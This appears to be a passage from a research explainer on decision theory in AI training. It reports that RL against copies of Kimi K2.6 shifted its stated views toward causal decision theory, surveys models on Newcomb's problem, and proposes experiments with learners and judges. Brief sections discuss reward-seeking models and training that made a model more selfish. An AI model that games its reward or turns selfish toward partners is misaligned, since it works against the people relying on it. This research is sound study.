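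The experimenters also used DTBench, a set of handwritten multiple-choice questions that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 537 questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands Newcomb-like problems. The other 130 measure its attitude, for example whether it would recommend one-boxing.

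On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from ones that only evidential decision theory supports to ones that only causal decision theory supports, and 2 changed the other way. The net change of 22 is about a third of the answers that only evidential decision theory had supported before.

| Type of question | Evidential to causal | Causal to evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties | 8 | 0 |
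| A predictor | 7 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma against copies | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt (a game in which cooperating pays only if others do too) | 3 | 0 |
| Abstract | 3 | 2 |

The research note's title is about what Kimi likes, and the experimenters stress that the change extends to abstract questions. The evidence for this comes mainly from the open question. The benchmark alone gives little support, since only 3 abstract answers moved towards causal decision theory and 2 moved away.

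Training had a smaller effect on answers to a question about LessWrong, an internet forum where decision theory is a popular subject. The model was told that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among the forum's users in a 2013 survey, and was asked whether it agreed more with evidential or causal decision theory. Kimi answered "causal" in 12% of samples before training and 25% afterwards, so most answers were still evidential.

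Kimi's answers after training also depended on how the question was worded. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no in all 20 samples both before and after training. In its written reasoning, it argued its way to the forum's view that cooperation is rational. Training seems to have changed which argument Kimi uses first, and mentioning LessWrong was enough to bring back the argument for cooperating.

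With 1,000 samples, the change on the open question is far too large to be sampling noise. All the samples come from one trained model, though, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. An earlier run had broadly similar results, but the experimenters changed the prompts partway through.

The researchers think it very unlikely that a company would train a commercial model on such direct copies of the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they designed the experiment to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. More general training with several agents might involve similar pressure, possibly much more of it, but the pressure would probably be weaker and noisier. Later training might also easily override the effect. They have no good estimate of its size in realistic training.

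They also describe some possible defences. A model that always chose the policy it would want all its copies to follow would cooperate every time in the standard prompts, so training would never have a defecting answer to reinforce. This fails if a lone defector earns 4, because the best shared policy then cooperates only 75% of the time. A model that can't randomise reliably will produce some defecting answers by some means other than randomising, and training will reinforce them. A tool that supplies random numbers would help. Another option is to instruct the model to reason causally during this training, in the hope that it will stop once the instruction is removed, though the experimenters worry that this could backfire.

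### Learning to defect without learning a decision theory

Perhaps Kimi just became more selfish. Defecting against a copy resembles exploiting a partner, so a model that learned to exploit partners might also start to give answers that sound like causal decision theory.

Training on a prisoner's dilemma can make a model more selfish. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) trained a language model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then tested it on the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split money with another, on a standard measure of how people weigh their own payoffs against others', and on a narcissism questionnaire. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

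The opponent in that study wasn't a copy of the model, so its choices didn't follow the model's policy. An evidential reasoner has no special reason to cooperate with such an opponent, and training could teach defection without favouring either decision theory. If Kimi's training also taught defection as a side effect, that could explain many of the changed answers on DTBench. Of the 24 answers that became causal, 14 were to questions about several parties, a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, where the causal answer may also be the selfish one.

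Selfishness is a poor explanation for the answers to the 7 questions about predictors. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers both want as much money as possible, and neither choice takes money from anyone else, so a more selfish model has no more reason to take both boxes than a less selfish one. Selfishness also doesn't obviously lead a model to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct.

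A habit of dominance reasoning would explain these results better. In the prompts, defection earns more whatever the copy does, and answers that gave this argument and ended in defection received higher grades. The same argument supports two-boxing, and textbooks associate it with causal decision theory. A commenter on the research note similarly suggested that Kimi's training text might link causal decision theory with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas.

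A player with this habit isn't quite a causal decision theorist. If the other player moves second and copies the first player's move, the payoff table stays the same, so a player who only checks for dominance still defects. A causal decision theorist cooperates, because cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. The experiment doesn't distinguish checking for dominance from causal reasoning, and it has no control run in which Kimi learns to defect against an unrelated player. The results are therefore decent evidence that this training makes Kimi's stated views more causal, and weaker evidence that Kimi works out what its actions would cause.

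### What models say without such training

Before this kind of training, most models seem to favour one-boxing. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) describes an informal survey from early 2026 in which seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. Three were from Chinese companies (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) and four from American ones (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5).

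The survey then replaced the million dollars with $1,001, so a successful one-boxer gains only a dollar more than someone who finds the opaque box empty and takes $1,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing, and Gemini became much less confident. Qwen declined to give a personal answer this time. Claude still chose one box but said that part of the appeal had been the size of the original prize.

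DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is about $991 for one-boxing and $1,010 for two-boxing. DeepSeek therefore took both boxes, while Grok still took one. The survey's author regards Grok's choice as more principled. But an evidential decision theorist would also take both boxes, since one-boxing has the higher evidential value only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek's switch to two boxes is therefore not evidence that it follows causal decision theory.

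Another question presented the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner abstains, as with the kitten and the parasite. Six models chose to smoke, though Kimi gave its answer with little confidence, and Qwen again declined.

One-boxing together with smoking fits functional decision theory, because a predictor may be running the agent's decision procedure but the gene isn't. The survey's author concludes that the models most closely match this theory, but other explanations also fit. An evidential theorist who accepts the tickle defence would also make both choices, as would an agent that maximises policy value, or a causal reasoner that one-boxes because it might be the predictor's simulation.

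The survey was small, and its author acknowledges several weaknesses. The word "personal" in the prompts may have influenced the answers, two of the models had access to the author's account settings, and the reported confidence changed with the phrasing. Repeating the questions without logging in gave about the same results.

The Kimi experimenters also put their open question to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All 100 samples from each model named functional decision theory, although Fable's often also expressed a liking for a broader family of similar theories. This is much better evidence of a stable answer than a single conversation, but it doesn't show where the answer comes from. The survey lists several possible explanations, including the prevalence of such views in online writing about decision theory, the preferences of human raters during training, and the models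 having found the correct answer.

A commenter on the Kimi experiment suggested that models just say what they expect the user to want, since people who bring up functional decision theory are mostly fans of it. The open question didn't name any theory, which weakens this objection a little, but asking about the subject at all may be enough of a hint.

DTBench was built to distinguish evidential from causal answers, and functional decision theory nearly always gives the same answer as evidential decision theory, so the benchmark can't show which non-causal theory a model's answers reflect. More importantly, all of these results are about what models say. A model asked about Newcomb's problem gets no reward for either choice, and it may behave differently in a task where it is rewarded and doesn't recognise the puzzle.

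### Do reward-seeking models act causally?

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2026 that reward-seeking models will probably follow causal decision theory. The Kimi experimenters cite his argument only briefly, but the group-relative arithmetic shows how this could happen.

A model that chooses answers because it expects them to earn a high reward in the current episode needs some way to estimate that reward. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates and gets a grade below its group's average if it reasons evidentially, but defects and gets a grade above the average if it reasons causally. Training therefore strengthens the causal way of estimating reward, even if the model has no opinion about decision theory, and the model may go on using it in other situations.

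The argument appears to conflict with the surveys. The Kimi experimenters observe that stronger models have so far favored causal decision theory less, even though companies train them with a lot of reinforcement learning. One of DTBench's developers replied in the comments that AI companies probably haven't yet done much of the kind of multi-agent training that would have this effect.

Companies may also reward copies as a team. If each copy receives the sum of both payoffs in the standard prompts, it earns 2 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does. Cooperating then adds 1 whatever the other copy does, so training reinforces it. One commenter expected such training to push models away from causal decision theory. It isn't obvious that it would, because a causal decision theorist maximizing the team's reward would also cooperate. The effect would depend on whether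 the model learns to cooperate to increase the shared reward or because the copies are similar.

Much of the discussion in the comments concerned how far the argument depends on randomness. In ordinary training, all the answers in a group come from the same weights and differ only because of random sampling. A predictor that reads the policy therefore makes the same forecast for every answer in the group, so two-boxing answers get a higher reward.

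The result reverses if the environment shares the random draw. If each of Kimi's answers had played against a copy with the same random seed, both copies would always have written the same answer, so a cooperating answer would have earned 1 and a defecting answer 0. Relative to the group average of c, cooperation would have scored 1 − c and defection −c, so every mixed group would have pushed Kimi towards cooperation.

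A commenter asked whether adding random noise to the weights would also change the result. Each answer in a group would then come from a slightly different policy, and one-boxing answers would more often come from policies that the predictor predicts will one-box. Another commenter thought this might make training reinforce one-boxing, depending on the numbers. The variance formula for data from several policies suggests that a small amount of noise wouldn't do this. If half the answers came from versions with p = 0.6 and half from versions with p = 0.4, only 4% of the variation in actions would be between policies, and two-boxing would still appear 4.6 better in the numerical Newcomb problem. Noise would also have little effect in Kimi's setup, because each answer's grade depends on the whole group. For it to have more effect, each altered version would have to play against its own copy.

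Giving each instance a different random string before the prediction doesn't help either, even though the model could then one-box with a different probability for each string and the predictor could respond to that probability. A commenter worked through a simple case in which each string has its own adjustable probability. In that case, training effectively compares answers to the same string, and two-boxing still earns more than one-boxing.

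The argument that reward-seeking leads to causal behaviour is sound for standard policy-gradient training if the environment can't predict the sampling noise and each copy earns its own payoff. It applies less to a model that trains mostly on team rewards or on ordinary tasks without copies or predictors. It is also uncertain whether behaviour learned in training carries over to other settings. Kimi's change of opinion is only indirect evidence that it does, since the experimenters mainly measured its stated views.

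### When a judge supplies the reward

One participant in the same discussion claimed that PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, produces evidential decision theorists. Others disagreed, but the two sides had different rewards in mind. Both agreed that training produces causal decision theorists when the reward comes straight from the payoff table. The original claim was about training in which another model judges the answers, and the participant cited Oesterheld's paper on approval-directed agency in support.

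An approval-directed agent tries to maximise the score it receives from an overseer (the judge). The judge wants the agent to achieve some goal in the world, with utility U, and scores each action by the expected value of U. The judge uses a decision theory to calculate the score, and the agent uses its own to decide which action will lead to the highest score.

An evidential judge calculates E(U | a, o), where a is the agent's action and o is whatever else the judge has observed. A causal judge treats the action as an intervention and calculates E(U | do(a), o). The agent then maximises either E(R | a) or E(R | do(a)), where R is the score.

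Oesterheld proves that the agent follows the judge's decision theory if the judge scores the action without learning anything about the outcome, and its own decision theory if the judge scores the action after learning the outcome.

Suppose the predictor forecasts the action with 90% accuracy, the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. The judge can't see inside the boxes, so it scores each choice by its expected payoff. An evidential judge scores one-boxing 9 and two-boxing 6. A causal judge that considers the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty scores one-boxing 5 and two-boxing 10.

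Once the judge's scores are fixed, the agent's own decision theory makes no difference to which action it prefers. Its action causes the score directly, and nothing else connects the two, so causal and evidential agents expect the same score from each action. Even a causal agent will therefore one-box if the judge is evidential.

Now suppose the judge sees how much the agent has won before giving a reward. If the agent wins 10, both kinds of judge give it a reward of 10, because they already know the amount and learn nothing more about it from the action. The agent has to predict its winnings itself. An evidential agent expects 9 from one-boxing and 6 from two-boxing, so it takes one box. A causal agent with the same 50% credence in a full box expects 5 from one-boxing and 10 from two-boxing, so it takes both.

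| What the judge knows when scoring | Judge's theory | Evidential agent | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the action | Evidential | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Only the action | Causal | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
| The outcome | Either | One-boxes | Two-boxes |

The proof for a judge who knows the outcome mostly relies on the law of total expectation, by which nobody can expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. When the agent averages the judge's estimate of U over everything the judge might observe, the result is the agent's own estimate. The observation has to be informative enough that taking the action into account wouldn't change the judge's estimate under either theory, but it needn't reveal U exactly.

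Causal and evidential theorists agree about how much money a two-boxer probably ended up with, and disagree only about whether that estimate should guide the choice. If a causal judge who hasn't seen the outcome scores the agent by its expected winnings after the fact, one-boxing gets 9 and two-boxing gets 6, so the agent learns to one-box. To train the agent to two-box, which they consider rational, causal judges have to give scores they consider inaccurate estimates of what the agent achieved.

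Oesterheld's analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, but it combines easily with the earlier results on policy gradients. If the judge's score depends only on the action, each action has a fixed reward, so REINFORCE has no response term to leave out, and the learner moves towards the action the judge scores highest. If the score is based on the actual winnings and the predictor reads the policy, the learner moves towards two-boxing. Kimi's grades were of the second kind, since they came from the payoffs against the other answers in its group.

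Whether an evidential judge favours one-boxing or cooperation depends on what it knows about the agent. Suppose a judge reads one of Kimi's answers to a standard prompt without seeing the copy's answer. If the judge assumes that Kimi either always cooperates or always defects, it expects a payoff of 1 after cooperation and 0 after defection. But if it knows from past samples that Kimi cooperates with probability c, it learns nothing new about the copy from the answer. It then expects 2c − 1 after cooperation and 2c after defection, so it reinforces defection, as happened with rewards from the payoff table. This is the tickle defence, with the judge's knowledge in place of the agent's.

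A judge that followed functional decision theory would presumably score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0 even if it were given c, because it would score each answer by what happens when every copy gives it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol state a preference for that theory, so using one of them as the judge might push the trained model towards cooperation, though it isn't clear that their grades would match this stated preference. A judge that applied the standard solution to a prisoner's dilemma would reward defection.

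Designers who want the judge's theory to prevail should therefore have the judge score actions before it learns anything new about their results. The scores will be less accurate, which may slow down learning. In practice, a judge will often have partial information about the results, for example when it reads a model's program and also sees the results of a few tests. Oesterheld doesn't analyse such mixed cases in detail, and advises designers to ensure the agent and the judge follow the same decision theory.

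The proofs also assume that the judge has all the information the agent has. This is harder to guarantee when the agent is a highly capable language model and the judge is a person or a weaker model. If the agent has private evidence that the opaque box is full, a judge who sees only the action can't use that evidence, so the score no longer reflects the best estimate of what the agent achieved under either theory.

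## Experiments that would tell the theories apart

A learner may one-box in Newcomb's problem for at least four reasons. It may treat its action as evidence about the prediction, or it may score whole policies, as evolution strategies do. The predictor may have access to the action itself, in which case any competent learner will one-box. Or the learner may be relying on old estimates that mix rewards from past policies, like the ε-greedy Q-learner that one-boxed 98% of the time. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the predictor's input, the agent's observations or how long old rewards affect the learner's estimates, and check whether the one-boxing stops.

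Few experiments have told the theories apart. Meyer and colleagues varied only the accuracy of the forecast. At each level of accuracy, the forecast matched the learner's action at a fixed rate, so the learners could one-box without scoring policies or relying on old estimates.

### Predictions for five learners

The table gives the expected choices in the numerical Newcomb problem, derived from the update rules rather than from a published source. The predictions assume that every learner keeps exploring a little and credits each action only with the reward from the same round. The softmax learner's temperature falls slowly. In the evolution strategy, each altered copy has its own trial and its own prediction, and population-based training uses a group of REINFORCE learners. "Older copy" means the policy from a fixed number of rounds ago, and "past actions" means that the predictor expects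 the agent to repeat its last action. "Tested" marks cells with a close published equivalent.

| Learner | Predictor reads the sampled action | Predictor reads the current policy | Predictor reads an older copy | Predictor reads past actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | One-boxes: it earns 10 against 5 (tested) | Unclear: either choice can last, depending on the start | Two-boxes if its memory is short, otherwise unclear | Two-boxes if its memory is short, otherwise unclear (tested with a long memory) |
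| Q-learning, softmax | One-boxes: it earns 10 against 5 | Two-boxes: its policy passes through mixtures where two-boxing earns 5 more | Two-boxes: it earns 5 more under any forecast | Two-boxes: successive draws are almost independent |
| REINFORCE | One-boxes: the slope is +5 | Two-boxes: the slope is −5 (tested in a language model) | Two-boxes: the slope is −5 | Two-boxes: the slope is −5 (tested) |
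| Evolution strategy | One-boxes: one-boxing copies earn more | One-boxes: each copy changes its own forecast | One-boxes if a trial lasts more than twice the delay | One-boxes if a trial lasts more than two rounds |
| Population-based training | One-boxes: both loops favour it | Unclear: learning lowers p and selection raises it | Unclear: the same conflict, with weaker selection if the delay is long | Unclear: large populations and frequent selection favour one-boxing (tested) |

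The last column changes if training credits each action with later rewards. REINFORCE then one-boxes if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. A Q-learner must also observe its last action to one-box. Without that information it has only one state, so the same future value is added to the estimates for both actions and doesn't affect which is higher.

Perhaps the most surprising prediction is that a delay of one round should end the one-boxing regime for an ε-greedy learner that faces an older copy of its policy and has a learning rate of 0.25. Suppose exploration has just pushed the estimate for two-boxing above the 10 for one-boxing. The learner switches, earns 15 once because the forecast is out of date, and then earns 5 per round until its estimate for two-boxing falls below 10. When it returns to one-boxing, the forecast is still for two-boxing, so the opaque box is empty and the estimate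 for one-boxing drops to 7.5. The learner goes straight back to two-boxing. Two more failed returns lower the estimate for one-boxing to 5.6 and then 4.2. Two-boxing always earns at least 5, so its estimate stays higher from then on.

A learner that averages its whole history could survive this, because one empty box hardly changes an average over thousands of rounds. This fits the results of Krueger and colleagues, whose Q-learner averaged all its rewards and sometimes kept cooperating with its own past. An easy test of the prediction would be to rerun that experiment with a constant learning rate of 0.25.

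### The shared-seed test

Two copies of a learner play a twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the numerical Newcomb problem. In one condition, the copies use the same random numbers to draw their actions, so they always act alike. In the other, they use different random numbers and share only their policy.

A policy that cooperates with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average whether the random numbers are shared or separate, so a learner that scores whole policies should cooperate in both conditions. A learner that scores individual actions, such as REINFORCE, should learn to cooperate when the numbers are shared, because cooperating then earns 10 and defecting earns 5. It should learn to defect when they are separate, because defecting then earns 5 more than cooperating, whatever p is.

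The experimenter can also vary how often the copies share random numbers. If they share them in a fraction s of rounds, cooperating earns 10s − 5 more on average than defecting, so REINFORCE should switch from defecting to cooperating as s rises past 0.5. A learner that switched at a different value would be using something other than the average reward of each action.

A small programming error could turn one condition into the other. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2022) describes the problem for game characters that learn to ignore a player they can see. The training environment runs the character's policy to find what it would have done if the player had been invisible. If the policy draws from a pseudo-random number generator, each call changes the generator's state, so a second call may return a different action even though the policy hasn't changed. In the shared-seed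 test, this would make the copies' actions independent and reverse the direction of learning.

Alexander and Pedersen's remedy is to give each policy its own random number generator and advance that generator only when the policy trains, not when something calls the policy. The experimenter should also record how often the two copies act alike. They should act alike in every round if they share random numbers, and in about half of the rounds if they use separate ones and p = 0.5.

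### A frozen predictor

If the predictor always reads a saved copy of the policy from the start of training, the agent can no longer improve the forecast by changing its policy. With a saved policy of p = 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 14 for the rest of the experiment. An evolution strategy that one-boxes against a predictor that reads the current policy should therefore two-box against this one. REINFORCE should two-box against both predictors, because its update never included the policy's effect on the forecast.

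A learner that still one-boxes when the predictor is frozen isn't doing so for the reward. It may have stopped exploring or, if it is a language model, may just be repeating a familiar answer to the puzzle. Freezing the predictor can't distinguish policy search from the ε-greedy learner's mixture of old rewards, because both should switch to two-boxing.

### Showing the agent the prediction

The experimenter can distinguish policy search from these other explanations by letting the agent see into the opaque box. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p when it sees a full box and always takes both boxes when it sees an empty one. The predictor reads p and fills the box with that probability, using its own random numbers. The average reward rises from 5 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1, so a learner that scores whole policies should still one-box when it sees a full box.

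A Q-learner that keeps separate estimates for full and empty boxes should learn to two-box whatever its starting point. When the box is full, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 15. When it is empty, they earn 0 and 5. These rewards don't depend on the policy, so old estimates stay accurate as the policy changes. An evidential reasoner should also two-box.

The predictor must not have access to the agent's random numbers in this test. If it did, the agent would never two-box when the box is full, so it couldn't learn what doing so earns.

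### A hidden common cause

Evidential choice does worse in the earlier parasite example, where the parasite makes the agent fond of kittens and lowers its reward by 10, while petting a kitten raises its reward by 1. To test a learner that collects its own data with this example, the experimenter has to make the parasite affect what the learner does.

One experiment would infect the agent in half of the episodes and secretly override its choice in 60% of all episodes, making infected agents pet the kitten and healthy agents leave it alone. An agent that pets half the time when it is free to choose then pets in 80% of infected episodes and 20% of healthy ones. The average reward is −7 after petting and −2 after not petting, so a Q-learner that treats every action as its own learns not to pet. But petting always adds 1 to the reward, so a learner that scores whole policies should pet whenever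 it can, which earns 0.4 more per episode than never choosing to pet.

REINFORCE would also learn not to pet if the training code credited the overridden actions to the policy. The same algorithm would then make the evidential choice in this test but the causal choice when a predictor reads its policy. If the code discards the overridden episodes, the averages become −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, and both learners should pet. Running the test both ways would show whether an apparently evidential choice results from the learning rule or from how the code records who chose the action.

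### What to measure

Much of this can be tested without a long training run. The experimenter can hold the policy at p = 0.5, let the agent act, and compute each update without applying it. The sign of the average update shows which way the learner would move. For REINFORCE with a baseline of 7.5, the average update to the parameter θ, before multiplying by the learning rate, is −1.25 if the predictor reads the policy. The average over 100 rounds is typically five standard errors below zero. If the predictor has access to the sampled action, every round gives an update of exactly +1.25.

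For an evolution strategy, the equivalent experiment holds the central policy fixed and compares pairs of altered copies, such as p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. This takes longer because the copies differ by only 1 in average reward. With population-based training, the experimenter would have to measure the effects of learning and selection separately, since they can work in opposite directions.

For an ε-greedy Q-learner, the experimenter should record p and the share of each action over a long run, because the learner's one-boxing depends on changes of policy that the sign of one update doesn't show. The final policy alone can also mislead. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner may be heading for Damascus when the run stops, even though it went to Aleppo half the time. The average reward would distinguish this learner from one that tosses a fair coin each time.

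Averaging over many runs can hide the same kind of difference. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, SARSA appeared to choose at random when the forecast was about 75% accurate. The published curve is an average of 50 runs, so it doesn't show whether each run mixed the two actions or different runs settled on different actions. Plotting the runs individually would show which happened.

Experiments should systematically vary the starting estimates, the learning rate and the exploration rate. If the mixture of old rewards explains an ε-greedy learner's one-boxing, the one-boxing should disappear once ε exceeds about 14.6%, and it should rarely last at a learning rate of 1. It should also be rare in runs that start with a preference for two-boxing. None of these changes should stop an evolution strategy from one-boxing.

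Each setting needs more than a handful of runs. In the Q-learning experiment by Krueger and colleagues, cooperation prevailed in three of the five runs in the main text but only ten of all 30. If cooperation prevails in a third of runs on average, it will prevail in three or more out of five about 21% of the time. Even with 30 runs, the standard error of the estimated rate is nearly 9 percentage points.

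Another test is to change the payoffs, which should move the point at which a learner switches. In the oil-well problem, the robot's threshold is 75%, but Meyer and colleagues calculate that the human, who stands to lose 1,000,000 by attempting a repair alone, should require 99.9%. The published Newcomb simulations cover only the robot's side. The human's payoffs would be a harder test, because a single very large loss could dominate a learner's estimate for thousands of rounds.

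### Separating defection from causal reasoning

When a language model is trained by playing against copies of itself, we can already calculate the direction of the update, though it is less clear what the model learns from it. Kimi K2.6 became more favourable to causal decision theory after such training, but it may have learned to defect or to look for dominant choices rather than to reason about what its actions cause.

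A control run could give a second copy of the original model the same rewards against an opponent it has no connection with. The prompts would describe the opponent as an unrelated program that has already chosen, and the opponent would cooperate at the rate recorded at each step of the first run. Defecting would then earn 1 more than cooperating in the standard prompts, just as it does in a large group of copies. If the control model's views on decision theory changed as much as Kimi's did, something other than learning to reason causally about copies would have to explain the change.

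A third run could reward the model as if its copy always gave the same answer, which should train it to cooperate. If its stated views then moved away from causal decision theory, that would be better evidence that rewards from games against copies shift those views in both directions.

The held-out questions also need to distinguish between the explanations. Newcomb's problem and the Dictator Game would help to distinguish causal reasoning from selfishness. A prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent moves second and copies the first move would distinguish causal reasoning from a search for dominant choices. A question about the parasite would show whether a model that cooperates with copies also avoids harmless actions that are only evidence of something bad. Some questions should be tasks with a reward, worded so that they don't resemble a known puzzle, because a model's stated theory may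 not predict its choices.

This would not be very expensive by the standards of language-model research. The original run used about 36,000 answers, so five runs in each of the three conditions would need about 540,000. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* proposes a further project where one team tries to build a more realistic training process that makes models favour causal decision theory, and another tests ways to prevent that effect. The control runs would help this project too, because a method that prevents selfishness may not prevent causal reasoning.

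### Environments that simulate the agent

Some of the software for these tests already exists. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source library of "extended environments", which can simulate the agent and base rewards on what it would do in other circumstances. Each environment receives the code for creating untrained copies of the agent. It can train a copy on any history, including one that never happened, and then see which action the copy takes.

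Extended environments are more general than the Newcomblike decision process of Bell and colleagues, where the environment depends on the agent's policy at the current step. An extended environment could also depend on what the agent would do now if all its past rewards had been zero, or if it had learned at half the speed.

One environment in the library, Tempting Button, is close to Newcomb's problem. The agent sees a button in a quarter of the rounds. Pushing it earns 1 and not pushing it loses 1. In the other rounds, the agent's action has no effect. The environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if it would push and earns 1 if it wouldn't. Pushing is better whenever there is a button, but an agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per round, and one that never pushes averages +0.5.

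Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, and A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods. An agent that pushes with probability q earns 0.5 − q on average, so we can estimate how often it pushed from its score if the simulated agent pushes about as often as the real one. The last column adds these estimates to the published scores.

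| Algorithm | Average reward per round | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than tossing a coin, which would average 0. Learners that follow causal value would be expected to do this, and the result extends the pattern to widely used neural-network algorithms. PPO's better score could mean that it took the simulation into account, but slower learning would also have raised its average over the whole run. A version in which the environment simulates a frozen copy would help settle this. Pushing would then be the best policy, and a learner that pushed equally often in both versions would not be responding to the simulation.

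Experiments on Newcomb's problem itself require care when using the library, because Alexander and colleagues want agents to be "semi-deterministic". This means that two copies with the same training act identically within a run, for example because they use the same list of random numbers. A predictor that simulates such an agent in its actual situation gets the sampled action as well as the policy, so even REINFORCE should one-box. To test a predictor that has access only to the policy, the experimenter would have to give the simulated copy different random numbers.

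The paper also tests a modification called the reality check. A modified agent checks its history for actions it would not have taken, and if it finds one, it repeats one fixed action from then on. A real history never contains such an action, so the agent behaves normally. Many simulated histories do contain one, and the simulated agent then repeats the fixed action, which makes the rewards that depend on its behaviour easier to predict.

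To test the reality check, Alexander and colleagues combined two of their environments with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. One environment penalised the agent for acting differently from a copy that had received no rewards, and the other for acting differently from a copy with half its learning rate. In ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, the reality check significantly improved the performance of both DQN and PPO in both combinations. It wouldn't help in Tempting Button, where the simulated history changes only the latest observation and contains no action that the agent would not have taken. Where the reality check does help, the agent scores better because it has become easier to predict, not because it has learned to choose a policy for its effect on the predictor.

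Alexander and Pedersen suggest a different modification, which shows the agent what it would do in the simulated situation. They argue informally that this would help their game characters, which can avoid a penalty by matching the simulated action. In Tempting Button, an agent could then predict the reward in rounds without a button, including the points it loses for being willing to push. But it would still have no incentive to stop pushing, because a standard update would credit that reward to whatever the agent did in that round.

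Alexander and colleagues consider their example environments too simple to be good practical benchmarks, but that simplicity helps when testing the predictions above. Project-Newcomb, more recent code by Aryal and colleagues, may be easier to adapt. It covers Death in Damascus, the coordination game, and Newcomb's problem with adjustable predictor accuracy. The published Newcomb results are for a planner that already knows the payoffs, so they don't fill any cells in the table of predictions.

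The program passes both the agent's policy and its sampled action to the environment, so an experimenter could produce all four kinds of predictor by changing the policy input. That input could be the agent's current action probabilities, a saved older version of them, or a probability of 1 for either the action just drawn or the previous one. A Q-learner, a softmax learner and REINFORCE could all use this interface, since each can report the probabilities from which it draws its actions.
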